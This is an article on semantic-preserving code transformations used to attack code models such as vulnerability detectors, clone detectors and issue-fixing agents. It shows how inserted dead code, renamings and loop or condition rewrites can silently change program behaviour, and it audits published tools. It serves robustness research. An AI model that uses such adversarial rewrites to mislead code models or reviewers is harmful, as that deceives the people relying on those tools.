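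Java limits the damage from inserted declarations, because a variable declared between braces doesn't exist outside them. Inserting `if (false) { int total = 0; }` into `clear` would leave the cart working. But Java has its own rules about unreachable code:

```
while (false) { int k = 0; }
if (false) { int k = 0; }
```

The Java compiler rejects a `while (false)` loop because the statement inside it can never run. It accepts `if (false)` because Java makes an exception for `if`, so that programmers can switch debugging code on and off with a constant. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports that an attack called CARROT adds dead code with both patterns. Both are legal in C, but anyone who applies the attack to Java has to drop `while (false)`.

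An unreachable assignment can also stop a Java program from compiling. A lambda (a small function written inside another) can use a local variable of the surrounding method only if no code reassigns that variable. If a lambda uses `n`, inserting `if (false) { n = 0; }` in the surrounding method causes a compile error, even though the assignment would never run.

### Programs that inspect their own structure

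Mahmud and colleagues also conclude, for Python repositories, that code that never runs can "still change behavior", because a program can examine its own structure. For example, a function can call `locals()` to list its local variables, and an inserted variable would appear in the list. They therefore don't insert unused assignments into functions that do this.

Python treats a string at the start of a function as its documentation, which the program can read. If dead code is inserted before the string, Python no longer treats it as documentation, and a command-line tool that prints the documentation as help text will print "None" instead. Mahmud and colleagues place their insertions after the documentation string.

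Another of their transformations adds a method that does nothing to a class. This can go wrong if the class passes calls on to another object:

```
class Proxy:
    def __init__(self, target):
        self.target = target
    def __getattr__(self, name):
        return getattr(self.target, name)
```

Python calls `__getattr__` only when normal attribute lookup fails. Suppose a class `Proxy` has no `sort` method and uses `__getattr__` to forward calls to the list it wraps. `Proxy([3, 1]).sort()` then sorts the list. If someone adds a `sort` method with an unreachable body to `Proxy`, Python calls that method instead and the list stays unsorted. Mahmud and colleagues skip classes that define `__getattr__`, as well as several other kinds of class that control their own attributes.

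Their published conditions exclude classes that already declare a method with the chosen name, but do not mention inherited methods. If `Square` inherits a working `area` method from `Shape`, adding an empty `area` to `Square` overrides it, and the call returns `None`. This could happen in practice because they take the method names from the description of the issue that the agent has to fix, and such names often belong to existing methods. They ran 42,971 tests from three projects and found that no transformation changed an outcome. That is good evidence for most of the conditions, but the tests would expose this error only if an inserted name matched an inherited method that the tests call.

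### Wrapping code in an exception handler

A try/catch block runs some code and specifies what to do if the code raises an exception. Python writes it as `try` and `except`. The function below originally contained only `return int(text)`:

```
def parse(text):
    try:
        return int(text)
    except ValueError:
        pass
```

The two versions behave the same way for every valid number, but not for the input "abc". The original raises a `ValueError`, which a caller may rely on, for instance to ask the user for the number again. The rewrite catches and ignores the exception and returns `None`, so the caller carries on without a number.

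Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid this because their handler re-raises the exception. It has to re-raise the same exception, since a caller that handles only `ValueError` will not catch some other type. But the handler also stores the exception in a variable whose name the attack sets. In Python, `except Exception as rate: raise` makes `rate` local to the whole function, just as the unreachable assignment did in `price`. A function that reads a global `rate` would then fail even if its original code never raised an exception.

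Mahmud and colleagues use `except Exception: raise`, which needs no variable. They also skip any place where the program has redefined `Exception`, because the handler would then raise its own error. These precautions make the wrapper valid even when exceptions are observable.

### Inserted print statements

As with the logging statements in `indexOfTarget`, a print insertion is valid only if output doesn't count as observable. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* describes the added output as "irrelevant to the program logic", which cannot be right for programs whose whole result is their output:

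```
print("start")
print(1 + 2 + 3)
```

The original has only the second line and prints 6. A program that expects a number on the first line of the output would now read "start" instead. Programming exercises are often checked this way. The Java program from Wen and colleagues, for example, prints its answer, so an automatic judge that compares the output with the expected number would mark a version with an extra line of output as wrong.

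Whether an inserted statement changes a program's behaviour can depend on where it is placed. If a Python function ends with a `return`, a print statement placed after it never runs, so the output stays the same. The Java compiler rejects the same insertion because it doesn't allow a statement directly after a `return`.

### Which published insertions are valid?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues insert `if (false) { int k = 0; }` at the beginning or end of the method, as with the print statement, and the attack chooses a name to replace `k`. In Java, this is close to harmless. The guard is constant, the variable exists only between the braces, and the remaining mistakes (a name that a parameter already has, or a position after a `return`) cause compile errors rather than silent changes. In Python, the equivalent assignment can break a function, as in the `price` example. Ramakrishnan and colleagues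 require different placeholders to receive different names, but this doesn't prevent the problem because a single insertion has only one placeholder.

Rabin and colleagues insert an unused string variable. This preserves return values, output and exceptions if the variable has a fresh name and is declared where the program can reach it. Two of the researchers reviewed the code and inspected a sample of the transformed programs by hand. The transformation applied to 370,927 methods in their largest dataset alone, so such a sample could easily miss a rare name clash with a field.

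DIP, an attack from 2023, is harder to judge. According to *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, DIP takes a statement from another piece of code, wraps it in an unused variable and inserts the result. The review concludes that DIP preserves functionality and compilability because it inserts dead code. This argument is circular unless something else ensures that the code is dead. If the variable holds the statement as text, as in `String k = "count++;";`, the statement never runs, and choosing a variable name not already in use is nearly enough to preserve behaviour. If the program evaluates the statement to fill the variable, as in `int k = count++;`, the insertion changes `count`.

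| Insertion | Observables it can preserve | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| `if (false)` block, Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Return values, output, exceptions | Fresh name; in Java, no position after a `return` |
| Try/catch that passes the exception along, Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Return values, output, exceptions | Fresh name for the exception variable |
| Print statement, Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Return values, exceptions | Output must not count as observable, unless the statement never runs |
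| Unused string, Rabin and colleagues | Return values, output, exceptions | Fresh name; no position after a `return` |
| Statement in an unused variable, DIP | Return values, output, exceptions | Fresh name; the statement must be stored as text or have no side effects and raise no exceptions |

All these verdicts assume that the program doesn't inspect its own structure.

### Safe insertions and their cost

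Four rules prevent most of these failures. An inserted name must be fresh, which in Python means it must also differ from every global and built-in name the function uses. Guards must be constants such as `false`. The inserted code must not contain calls, such as `next` or `print`, or write to existing variables, as `i++` does. Initialisers should also be constants, because an expression with no calls or writes, such as a division, can still raise an exception.

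Inserting a `yield` or displacing a function's documentation can satisfy all the rules and still change behaviour. A safe transformation therefore also needs a list of permitted statements and positions for each language. In C, inserting code next to a macro or a branch without braces causes further problems.

Such rules are much easier to apply to a fixed template than to freely written code. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* asks a large language model to insert one to four "semantically inert local lines" and leave the original code unchanged, but the model may still insert a line that is not inert. The paper also aims for syntactic validity, but the insertions in `price`, `Cart` and `parse` are all syntactically valid too. Researchers who use this method would have to check every inserted line.

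Keeping transformations safe means allowing fewer rewrites. Requiring fresh names barely limits an attack, since Ramakrishnan and colleagues' models have an input vocabulary of 15,000 entries and a single method uses few of them. Excluding whole transformations can weaken it more. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the stronger of their two attacks, print statements hurt code2seq the most. It lost 7.8 points of F1 to the try/catch wrapper, but only 2.9 to the `if (false)` block. Seq2seq, a model that reads code as a sequence of word fragments, lost 9.4 points to the wrapper, 7.7 to the block and 6.1 to print statements. Allowing only the block would therefore keep much of the attack's strength against seq2seq, but would make code2seq look considerably more robust.

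Constant guards and unused variables are also easy to spot. A cleaning step can automatically delete `if (false)` blocks before the code reaches the model, but removing a more elaborate guard would require analysing its arithmetic. Mahmud and colleagues noticed that agents often detected the changes and restored the original repository when there were too many misleading insertions, so they limited the number of files with insertions.

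They skip any place where they cannot establish from the code that a transformation is safe. Their full set of transformations, which includes renaming and loop changes, still lowered the share of issues that agents resolved by up to 6.7 percentage points, with a statistically significant drop in 6 of 16 configurations, so conservative rewrites can still reveal weaknesses. But skipping systematically excludes some kinds of code, such as classes with unusual attribute handling and functions that inspect their own variables. An agent that copes well with the remaining rewrites may still be fragile on that code.

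## What goes wrong in C and C++?

Unlike Python and Java files, C and C++ files go through a preprocessor before the compiler parses them. The preprocessor copies header files into the source (`#include`), replaces macros with their definitions (`#define`), and drops sections meant for other builds (`#ifdef`). A tool that parses the source file directly therefore works on a different program from the one that will run.

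Research on vulnerability detection relies heavily on C and C++. Hort and colleagues applied their transformations to Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C and C++ functions labelled vulnerable or not vulnerable. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) traces the functions to two open-source projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU.

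### Macros

Inside a macro definition, `#v` turns the argument `v` into a string:

```
#define SHOW(v) printf("%s = %d\n", #v, v)
int total = 6;
SHOW(total);
```

This prints "total = 6". If someone renames the variable to `sum`, every use still refers to the right declaration, but the program prints "sum = 6".

The operator `##` glues two pieces of text into one name:

```
#define CFG(n) cfg_##n
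int cfg_size = 8;
int limit(void) {
    int cfg_size = 64;
    return CFG(size);
}
```

The preprocessor turns `CFG(size)` into `cfg_size`, so `limit` returns 64. If someone renames the local variable to `max_size`, the macro still produces `cfg_size`, which now refers to the global variable, and `limit` returns 8. This happens even though `max_size` is a fresh name, which is enough to prevent most renaming errors. The local variable also looks unused in the source text, so a tool that deletes unused variables would cause the same error.

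A macro can also evaluate its argument more than once:

```
#define MAX(a, b) ((a) > (b) ? (a) : (b))
int x = next();
int m = MAX(x, 10);
```

Suppose `next()` returns 12 on the first call and 3 on the second. The code above sets `m` to 12. Merging the last two lines into `int m = MAX(next(), 10);` sets `m` to 3, because the macro calls `next()` once for the comparison and again for the result. If `MAX` were a function, `m` would still be 12.

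Inserting a line above a C `assert`, even a blank one, changes the message it prints on failure, because that message includes the current line number, `__LINE__`. Similarly, renaming a function changes any log message that includes `__func__`, which holds the current function's name. Risse and Böhme's transformations include inserting white space or comments and renaming the function, and the paper calls a transformation semantic-preserving if it leaves the vulnerability label unchanged. As with inserted print statements, these rewrites can be invalid if output counts as observable behavior.

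Even inserting a comment can change a program. One of Risse and Böhme's transformations copies code from the training set into the function as a comment. Comments between `/*` and `*/` do not nest in C, so if the copied code contains such a comment, its `*/` ends the outer comment and the compiler treats the rest of the copied code as part of the function. A tool can avoid this by removing the inner comments first.

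### Code that only some builds compile

This function calls a different library on Windows than on other systems:

```
int send_all(int len) {
    int size = len + 4;
#ifdef _WIN32
    return win_send(size);
#else
    return unix_send(len);
#endif
}
```

If a variable `size` is used only in the Windows branch of a program, a tool that analyses the Linux build finds no use of it and may delete it. The Linux program behaves as before, but the Windows version no longer compiles. Renaming `size` causes the same problem, because the tool changes the declaration but not the use in the Windows branch.

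A tool that ignores the directives can also break a program. It finds two `return` statements in a row and may delete the second as unreachable, although that is the only one compiled on Linux. Some programs put an opening brace in each branch of a conditional and share one closing brace after `#endif`, so the raw text has unbalanced braces even though every build is correct.

Under the earlier definition, the build configuration is part of the context, so a researcher who compiles and tests a rewrite only on Linux has no evidence that it preserves the Windows program's semantics.

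### Working on preprocessed code

One remedy is to run the preprocessor first and rewrite its output. This fixes all of the macro examples:

| Original code | After preprocessing | What changes for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| `SHOW(total)` | `printf("%s = %d\n", "total", total)` | Renaming the variable leaves the string alone, so the output stays the same |
| `CFG(size)` | `cfg_size` | The tool finds the use and renames it together with its declaration |
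| `MAX(x, 10)` | `((x) > (10) ? (x) : (10))` | The tool can tell that `x` occurs twice before it merges lines |
| `__LINE__` | A fixed number | Inserted lines no longer affect it |

Preprocessed code doesn't look like what programmers write. Including one standard header can add hundreds of lines, and a named constant such as `PI` becomes `3.14159`. A researcher can still compare a model's answers on the preprocessed original and the preprocessed rewrite, but this measures robustness on code that may be rare in the model's training data.

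Transformed code is difficult to turn back into ordinary source. *Code Obfuscation for the C/C++ Language* (2020) describes a tool that makes source code hard to read, and explains that the parser exposes very little about the code before preprocessing. The tool can restore header inclusions and macro uses, but it doesn't handle conditional compilation correctly.

Preprocessing also requires the macro definitions, which are often in header files. Devign's functions come without their headers, so the preprocessor cannot expand `MAX`. Researchers who want this protection need the whole project and its build settings.

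Some parsers keep the code for every build configuration instead of picking one. *Semantic Analysis of Macro Usage for Portability* (2024) cites several papers on the subject, including one on SuperC, a parser meant to handle "all of C". The transformation tools for code models are usually simpler. *NatGen* (Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) rewrites code to train a model to restore the original. It finds places to edit using tree-sitter, which parses the source text without expanding macros. The paper describes its data-flow analysis as approximated.

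### Inline assembly

C code can contain instructions for the processor, written in assembly language:

```
asm("addl %1, %0" : "+r"(total) : "r"(n));
```

On an x86 processor, this inline assembly statement adds `n` to `total`. The string contains the assembly code, and the names in parentheses are ordinary C variables. A renaming tool has to change those names too, or the statement will refer to a variable that no longer exists.

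RoPGen (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that changes coding style to make models that identify a program's author more robust. Hort and colleagues found that its renaming code did not consider assembly, which some Devign functions contain. They attribute such overlooked cases to differences between datasets, since a transformation may work well on the code its developers wrote it for.

Preprocessing doesn't help here because it leaves the inline assembly in place. The assembly string can also contain the name of a global variable, as in `asm("incl counter(%rip)")`. If someone renames `counter` in the C code, each file may still compile, but the linker, which combines the compiled files into a program, can't find the old name.

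### Loops

Nine of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues collected convert `for` loops to `while` loops, and nine do the reverse. Consider a loop that adds up the non-negative elements of an array:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    total += a[i];
}
```

The obvious conversion moves `int i = 0` in front of the loop and `i++` to the end of the body:

```
int i = 0;
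while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

On the array {3, 4}, both versions add 7 to `total`. On {3, −1, 4}, the first version adds 7, but the second loops forever at the −1. The first is a `for` loop, where `continue` jumps to the update `i++`. In the second, a `while` loop, `continue` jumps to the condition and skips `i++`, so `i` stays at 1. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why matching the shape of the code is not enough. The paper's tool must preserve the update on the `continue` path, and it skips loops whose control flow it cannot handle.

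Chakraborty and colleagues repair the conversion by copying the update in front of every `continue`, which is correct. But their stated rule also copies it in front of every `break`, and a `for` loop performs no update when it breaks. This matters in a search:

```
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] == key) break;
}
return i;
```

The original function returns 1 for the array {5, 8, 9} and the key 8. The rule changes the `if` statement to `if (a[i] == key) { i++; break; }`, so the function then returns 2. The mistake has no effect if nothing reads `i` after the loop, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

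A tool also has to know which loop a `continue` or `break` belongs to. If the body contains a `switch`, a `break` inside it leaves only the `switch`. Copying the update there would increase `i` twice in one pass. Macros make this harder, because they can hide entire loops, as *Advances in Semantic Patching for HPC-oriented Refactorings with Coccinelle* (2025) points out:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
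    FOREACH(p, list[i]) {
        if (p->skip) continue;
        total += p->n;
    }
}
```

If `FOREACH` expands to a loop, the `continue` belongs to that loop. A tool that doesn't expand the macro would match the `continue` to the outer loop and insert `i++` before it, so the program would skip a list each time it skips an element.

A `do` loop runs its body once before checking the condition. CloneGen, a tool presented in *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (2021), replaces it with a copy of the body followed by a `while` loop. The paper claims that all of CloneGen's transformations guarantee the same semantics. But if the body contains a `break`, the copied `break` is outside the new loop. The compiler normally rejects this, but if there is an outer loop, the code compiles and the `break` ends the outer loop instead.

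Xu and colleagues avoid the copy by turning `do B while (P);` into `while (true) { B if (!P) break; }`. This version requires that `B` contain no `continue` that applies to this loop. In a `do` loop, `continue` jumps to the check of `P`, but in the new loop it would skip the check.

### Moving declarations

Converting a loop can also change the scope of its variable. A variable declared in the header of a `for` loop exists only in that loop, but in the `while` version above, `i` still exists after the loop. If a function has two such loops in a row and a tool converts both, the new code declares `i` twice in the same scope and doesn't compile. Putting braces around each converted loop and its declaration solves this.

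Hort and colleagues found the opposite error in a transformation that moves declarations into control statements. A simple case would start from this code:

```
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = 1;
```

The transformation moves the declaration into the first loop:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = 1;
```

The second loop now uses a variable that doesn't exist. The compiler reports the error unless the file also has a global variable called `i`, in which case the second loop changes that one. Before moving a declaration, a tool therefore has to find every use of the variable, including those after the loop.

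`goto` statements create another difficulty:

```
int parse(int len) {
    int err = -1;
    if (len < 0) goto out;
    err = read_all(len);
out:
    return err;
}
```

For a negative length, this returns −1. A tool that checks only for shared variables might swap the first two statements, since they have none in common. The `goto` would then jump over `int err = -1;`, and the function would return an uninitialized variable. C allows this jump, but C++ rejects it. CloneGen's rule allows statements to be reordered only if they have neither a data nor a control dependency, and a correct check for control dependencies would prevent the swap.

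### Branches

C runs the statements of a `switch` from the matching label onwards until it reaches a `break`:

```
switch (level) {
case 2: total += 10;
case 1: total += 1;
}
```

For level 2, this adds 11, because execution falls through from the first case into the second. The following rewrite adds only 10:

```
if (level == 2) total += 10;
else if (level == 1) total += 1;
```

A correct conversion must copy the second addition into the branch for level 2 and evaluate the tested expression only once. If the program contains `switch (next())`, a chain of comparisons that each call `next()` would test different values.

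Converting `if` to `switch` can change what `break` does. Inside a loop, `if (x == 1) break;` ends the loop. If a transformation rewrites it as `switch (x) { case 1: break; }`, the `break` ends only the `switch`, and the loop continues. In Hort and colleagues' collection, four publications convert `if` to `switch`, and six convert `switch` to `if`.

An `if` without braces controls only the next statement. This function returns an average, or 0 if there are no elements:

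```
if (n == 0)
    return 0;
return total / n;
```

Suppose a tool inserts dead code before the first `return`:

```
if (n == 0)
    if (0) { }
    return 0;
return total / n;
```

The outer `if` now controls only the dead code, and the function always returns 0. With a total of 12 and four elements, the result changes from 3 to 0. Transformations that split one statement into several carry the same risk. In both cases, the tool should add braces around the original body first.

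### Conditions

C programmers often rely on the order of a condition to prevent a crash:

```
if (p && p->n > 0)
```

C evaluates the left side of `&&` first and skips the right side if the left is false. In `if (p && p->n > 0)`, the program therefore never reads `p->n` when `p` is a null pointer. In `if (p->n > 0 && p)`, it reads `p->n` first and will usually crash if `p` is null. The two conditions are logically equivalent, and they behave the same way in every test where `p` is valid.

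Swapping the sides of a comparison is safer, because C evaluates both anyway. Chakraborty and colleagues, for instance, change `low <= high` to `high >= low`. But evaluating one side must not affect the other. In `f() < x`, for example, `f` might change `x`. C doesn't fix which side is evaluated first, so a compiler may choose a different order after the swap.

Splitting a condition can lose an `else` branch. In `if (P && Q) A; else B;`, the program runs `B` when `P` or `Q` is false. A tool might rewrite this as `if (P) { if (Q) A; } else B;`, which does nothing when `P` is true and `Q` is false. To preserve the original behavior, the tool must also attach a copy of `B` to the inner `if`.

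The safest way to negate a condition is to put `!` in front of the whole condition. Replacing `!(a < b)` with `a >= b` works for integers but can fail for floating-point numbers, because `a < b` and `a >= b` are both false when either value is NaN ("not a number").

### Failures specific to C++

C++ allows several functions to share a name, and the compiler chooses between them by the types of the arguments (overload resolution). Renaming a function can change this choice, as in the earlier example where `smaller` became `max`, and so can rewriting a constant. One publication in Hort and colleagues' collection replaces characters with their ASCII codes, so that `'a'` becomes `97`. In C, `'a'` is an integer with the value 97, and `printf("%c", 97)` still prints the letter. In C++, `'a'` is a `char`, and how `std::cout` prints a value depends on the value's type. As a result, `std::cout <<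 'a'` prints "a", but `std::cout << 97` prints "97".

C++ also looks for functions in places that the call doesn't mention. If a call passes an object whose type belongs to a namespace (a named group of declarations), C++ searches that namespace too. This is called argument-dependent lookup:

```
namespace geo {
    struct Point { int x; };
    int size(Point p) { return p.x; }
}

template <class T> int count(T v) { return 1; }

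int main() {
    geo::Point p{7};
    std::cout << count(p);
}
```

This prints 1. Suppose someone renames the function template `count`, which accepts any type, to `size`. The call `size(p)` then has two candidates, because `p`'s type belongs to `geo` and C++ also considers the `size` function there. As in the `max` example, C++ prefers the ordinary function to the template, so the program prints 7. A tool that checks only the names directly visible at the call would miss the conflict. A fresh-name check would find it, but only if the tool can read the file that defines `geo`, which is often a header.

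Scope has a further effect in C++, because leaving a scope can run code. When an object's scope ends, C++ automatically calls its destructor, a function that cleans up after the object:

```
{
    std::lock_guard<std::mutex> lock(m);
    total += x;
}
report(total);
```

Here, `lock` prevents other threads that lock `m` from changing `total` at the same time. Its constructor locks `m`, and its destructor unlocks `m` at the closing brace. Removing the braces keeps `m` locked while `report` runs. If `report` also tries to lock `m`, the program will typically hang. Hort and colleagues' collection includes one publication that describes a transformation that adds or removes such braces.

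Nothing reads `lock`, so a tool that deletes unused variables may delete it. The program would still compile and give the right answer in any single-threaded test, but two threads could change `total` at once. Before a tool treats a C++ object as unused, it must also check that the object's constructor and destructor have no side effects.

### How NatGVD restricts its rewrites

*NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses structural rewrites to attack vulnerability detectors that represent a program as a graph. The attack splits assignments, converts loops, and negates, splits or reorders conditions. It leaves out variable renaming, which hardly affects such graphs, and dead code, which reviewers and analysis tools can recognise.

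NatGVD first parses each function with the Clang compiler and drops any that fail to parse. For each transformation, it then searches the syntax tree for the pattern and applies the transformation only where a validity constraint holds. For instance, it doesn't reorder a condition that contains an assignment or a function call, so it leaves `f() < x` alone. When it splits an assignment, it chooses a suitable type for each new variable, because storing a 64-bit intermediate result in a 32-bit `int` could lose part of the number.

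The constraint on reordering makes sense for comparisons, and all the published examples are comparisons, such as `err >= 0` becoming `0 <= err`. It would not be enough for `&&`. The condition `p && p->n > 0` contains no assignment or call, yet swapping its two parts can crash the program. Rath and colleagues argue more generally that changing conditional statements is safe if the order of side effects stays the same, but this example is an exception. They also give no explicit rule for loops that contain `continue`.

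Restricting the sites reduces the number of functions that the attack can use. Of the vulnerable functions that each detector had correctly flagged, Clang could parse between 81% and 85%, and the transformations applied to between 31% and 63%, depending on the detector. The results may therefore leave out some of the functions that depend most on missing headers.

Rath and colleagues report that all transformed files from Devign compiled. Two of the researchers also compared 100 randomly selected files, covering every type of transformation, with the originals by hand and judged all 100 to be equivalent. They report no test runs, and they didn't measure how many errors the constraints prevented.

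A hundred files is a small sample for this attack, which produced more than 28,000 rewrites from 178 functions in one experiment. Even if the sample were random and the reviewers never made a mistake, finding no errors in 100 files would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

Xu and colleagues tested their rewrites more thoroughly. They applied all 51 of their transformations in sequence, including loop, branch and condition rewrites, and rechecked each transformation's preconditions before every edit. They checked whether 2,655 rewritten C programs from OJClone, a collection of solutions to programming problems, would compile, and all of them did. They ran 782 of these programs on a total of 3,461 inputs and found no difference in exit status, printed output or written files. Structural rewrites can evidently be reliable when a tool checks each site, at least on complete programs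 of this kind. But these programs are much less likely than FFmpeg or QEMU to contain inline assembly or have several build configurations, so the result is weaker evidence for the code that researchers usually use to test vulnerability detectors.

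## How often do published transformations break programs?

Rath et al. and Xu et al. each tested their own transformations on datasets they had chosen. Researchers testing a new model often reuse transformation code published by others, and that code may fail on programs its developers never tried.

Hort and colleagues ran into this problem in a study they presented at a software-testing workshop in April 2025. They wanted to make vulnerability detectors more accurate by rewriting a function in several ways and combining a model's predictions for all the versions by vote. This method requires the rewrites to behave like the original, so they first checked whether the published transformations worked.

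### How the audit worked

Hort and colleagues searched the literature, followed up the reference lists, and found 28 publications with 94 different transformations. Nineteen of the publications shared their code. Hort and colleagues dropped the repositories that don't handle C or C++, as well as those with only one transformation, which excluded MHM and ALERT. Four repositories remained:

| Repository | Original purpose | Transformations |
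|---|---|---|
| RoPGen | Making models that identify a program's author more robust | 26 |
| CodeImitator | Disguising a program's author | 24 |
| LimitsOfML4Vuln, from Risse and Böhme | Testing vulnerability detectors | 9 |
| NatGen | Training a model to restore natural-looking code | 8 |

These counts add up to 67, but only 39 transformations were usable on Devign, which consists of single functions. Some of the others need a whole file, for instance because they add an import or change the `main` function. Some of CodeImitator's transformations also need a second file whose style they imitate.

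Hort and colleagues applied each of the 39 transformations to functions from Devign and read up to 20 of the results. If they found a function whose behaviour had changed, they rejected the transformation and could stop reading. They rejected 23 and kept 16, none of which came from NatGen.

### Why 23 of 39 is not an error rate for rewrites

The 59% figure is the share of transformations that Hort and colleagues rejected, and a single bad result was enough to reject one. A transformation that breaks one function in 20 counts the same as one that breaks every function, so the figure does not show that 59% of the rewrites in published experiments are invalid.

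Suppose that a share p of a transformation's rewrites is wrong. If someone checks 20 of them at random, the probability of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

| Share of rewrites that are wrong | Chance that 20 checks find an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 14% | 95% |

If each of the 39 transformations produced wrong code 4.4% of the time, the formula would give each a 59% chance of rejection, and the expected number of rejections would be 23, which is what Hort and colleagues found. They would also have found 23 if 23 transformations broke every function and the other 16 never failed. In that case, 59% of the rewrites would be wrong, assuming all the transformations were used equally often. Hort and colleagues don't report how many of the checked rewrites were wrong, so their audit can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

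A researcher who reused the code for one of these transformations on Devign without further checks would more likely than not have produced some invalid rewrites. Even an error rate of 4.4% would mean about 1,200 broken functions if the transformation applied to all 27,318 functions in the dataset.

### How reliable are the 16 that passed?

Twenty clean results don't show that a transformation is always correct. The usual way to express the remaining doubt is to ask how high the error rate could be before 20 clean results in a row became unlikely, meaning that they would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives

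p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A transformation that passed could still be wrong on up to about 14% of functions, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the 20 functions were a random sample and that the readers noticed every error. If all 39 transformations have the same error rate of 4.4%, the 16 that passed did so by chance.

There may be even less evidence for some of the 16. The Devign test set has 2,732 functions, and some transformations applied to only three of them. The full dataset is ten times larger, so the readers may have had 20 examples to read from the rest of it. If they saw only three, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 63%.

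Four of the 16 transformations applied to every function in the test set, and these change only whitespace, comments or dead code. A RoPGen transformation that changes how variables are initialised applied to 60% of the functions, and the rest applied rarely. A researcher who uses only the 16 will therefore mostly test models on superficial edits. These edits still changed many predictions, but we learn little from them about how a model handles a restructured loop or condition.

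The verdicts also depend on what counts as a change. Hort and colleagues require a rewrite to keep the same functionality, but they don't list which observable behaviors must stay the same. Adding a line can change an `assert` message that contains the line number, so someone who counts all output as observable might reject some transformations that Hort and colleagues kept. The failures they report can also be mild. In the loop-declaration fault, for example, the compiler would normally reject the rewrite before anyone could run it.

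### Faulty transformations or faulty reuse?

Some of the 23 failures may have come from how Hort and colleagues reused the code. They say they took implementations from the shared repositories, but also that they had to "re-implement" transformations, which could have introduced new mistakes. A transformation designed for whole files might also rely on declarations that a single function doesn't include.

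Hort and colleagues blame overlooked edge cases and differences between datasets, but these can't explain every fault, because some, such as NatGen's treatment of `break` in loops, are in the published rules.

The article describes only the loop-declaration and assembly faults in any detail and gives the verdict on each transformation in an online appendix. It is therefore hard to tell from the article alone how many of the 23 were errors in the original code, how many came from the move to single functions, and how many a compiler would have caught.

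NatGen's poor result matters less for its original purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues used the rewrites to train a model to restore the original code. If a rewrite contains a small bug, the model still learns to produce natural code and may even learn to repair the bug. In an adversarial test, the same rewrite could lead to the model being marked wrong even though the bug had changed the correct answer.

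Risse and Böhme's experiment on the quality of their transformations measured naturalness, not whether the transformations preserved semantics. They confirmed that the rewritten code was no less predictable to a language model than the original. This helps to show that the code resembles real software, but a change can look natural and still break a program. For example, `i <= n` is about as natural as `i < n`, but replacing `i < n` with `i <= n` can make a loop run past the end of an array.

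The 100 rewrites that Rath and colleagues inspected suggest that Devign's code can be rewritten correctly. This is compatible with Hort and colleagues' result if most of the failures they saw came from missing restrictions on where a transformation applies. However, Rath and colleagues were checking their own work, unlike Hort and colleagues.

### What others found when they ran the tests

*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also tests other people's tools. It introduces AntiAgent, which rewrites JavaScript programs to make it harder for language models to find vulnerabilities in them, and compares it with two existing tools, JS-Obfuscator and FPA. The original programs passed all 10,062 of their test cases. After JS-Obfuscator rewrote the programs, 88.46% of the test cases passed, and after FPA, 68.52%. AntiAgent's rewrites passed every test.

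One of the failures came from an inserted check that used a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. JavaScript keeps the text matched by the latest regular expression in shared variables such as `RegExp.$1`. A simple program might rely on this:

```
/(\d+)/.exec("order 66");
console.log(RegExp.$1);
```

This prints 66. Inserting the apparently useless line `/(a)/.test("a");` between the two statements makes the program print "a" instead. FPA didn't catch this kind of error because it ran the inserted code without the surrounding program.

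The percentages refer to test cases, so they don't show what share of programs or edits was wrong. In another failure, one moved assignment used a name before it was defined, and the error blocked 264 tests. A few faults of that size could account for much of JS-Obfuscator's shortfall. AntiAgent was also the researchers' own tool, so they had more reason to fix its problems than those in the two competing tools.

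*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) is a more systematic audit, covering rewrites by language models. Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to rewrite 364 Python programs and functions, once to make them faster and once to make them simpler, and to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. From the resulting 4,368 rewrites, Dristi and Dwyer removed those that timed out or did not compile, then ran each of the remaining 3,538 alongside its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs.

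They found a difference in 933 cases, or 26%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 19%, and Codestral the highest, at 35%. These are rates per rewrite, unlike the figure of 23 out of 39. The rates leave out 830 rewrites, some of which did not compile. If all 830 were invalid, the overall rate would be 40%, but some may have been correct programs that timed out because they were slow.

The error rate was 32% for whole programs from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and 22% for the short functions in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. These figures show that telling a language model to preserve behaviour is not enough, but they don't translate directly to adversarial attacks. The models were free to replace a whole algorithm, which is riskier than applying one fixed rule, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

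*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in work on attacks. The researchers had language models rewrite programs to disguise who had written them, then submitted the rewrites to LeetCode, a website that automatically tests solutions to programming problems. LeetCode rejected most of Llama's rewrites, so the researchers relied on GPT-4 instead.

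### What developers report about their own tools

Tool developers usually report much better results. In *AdvCodeGen*, Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite C and C++ functions according to 19 rules, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They report that 97.19% of the rewrites compile and 91.88% pass unit tests.

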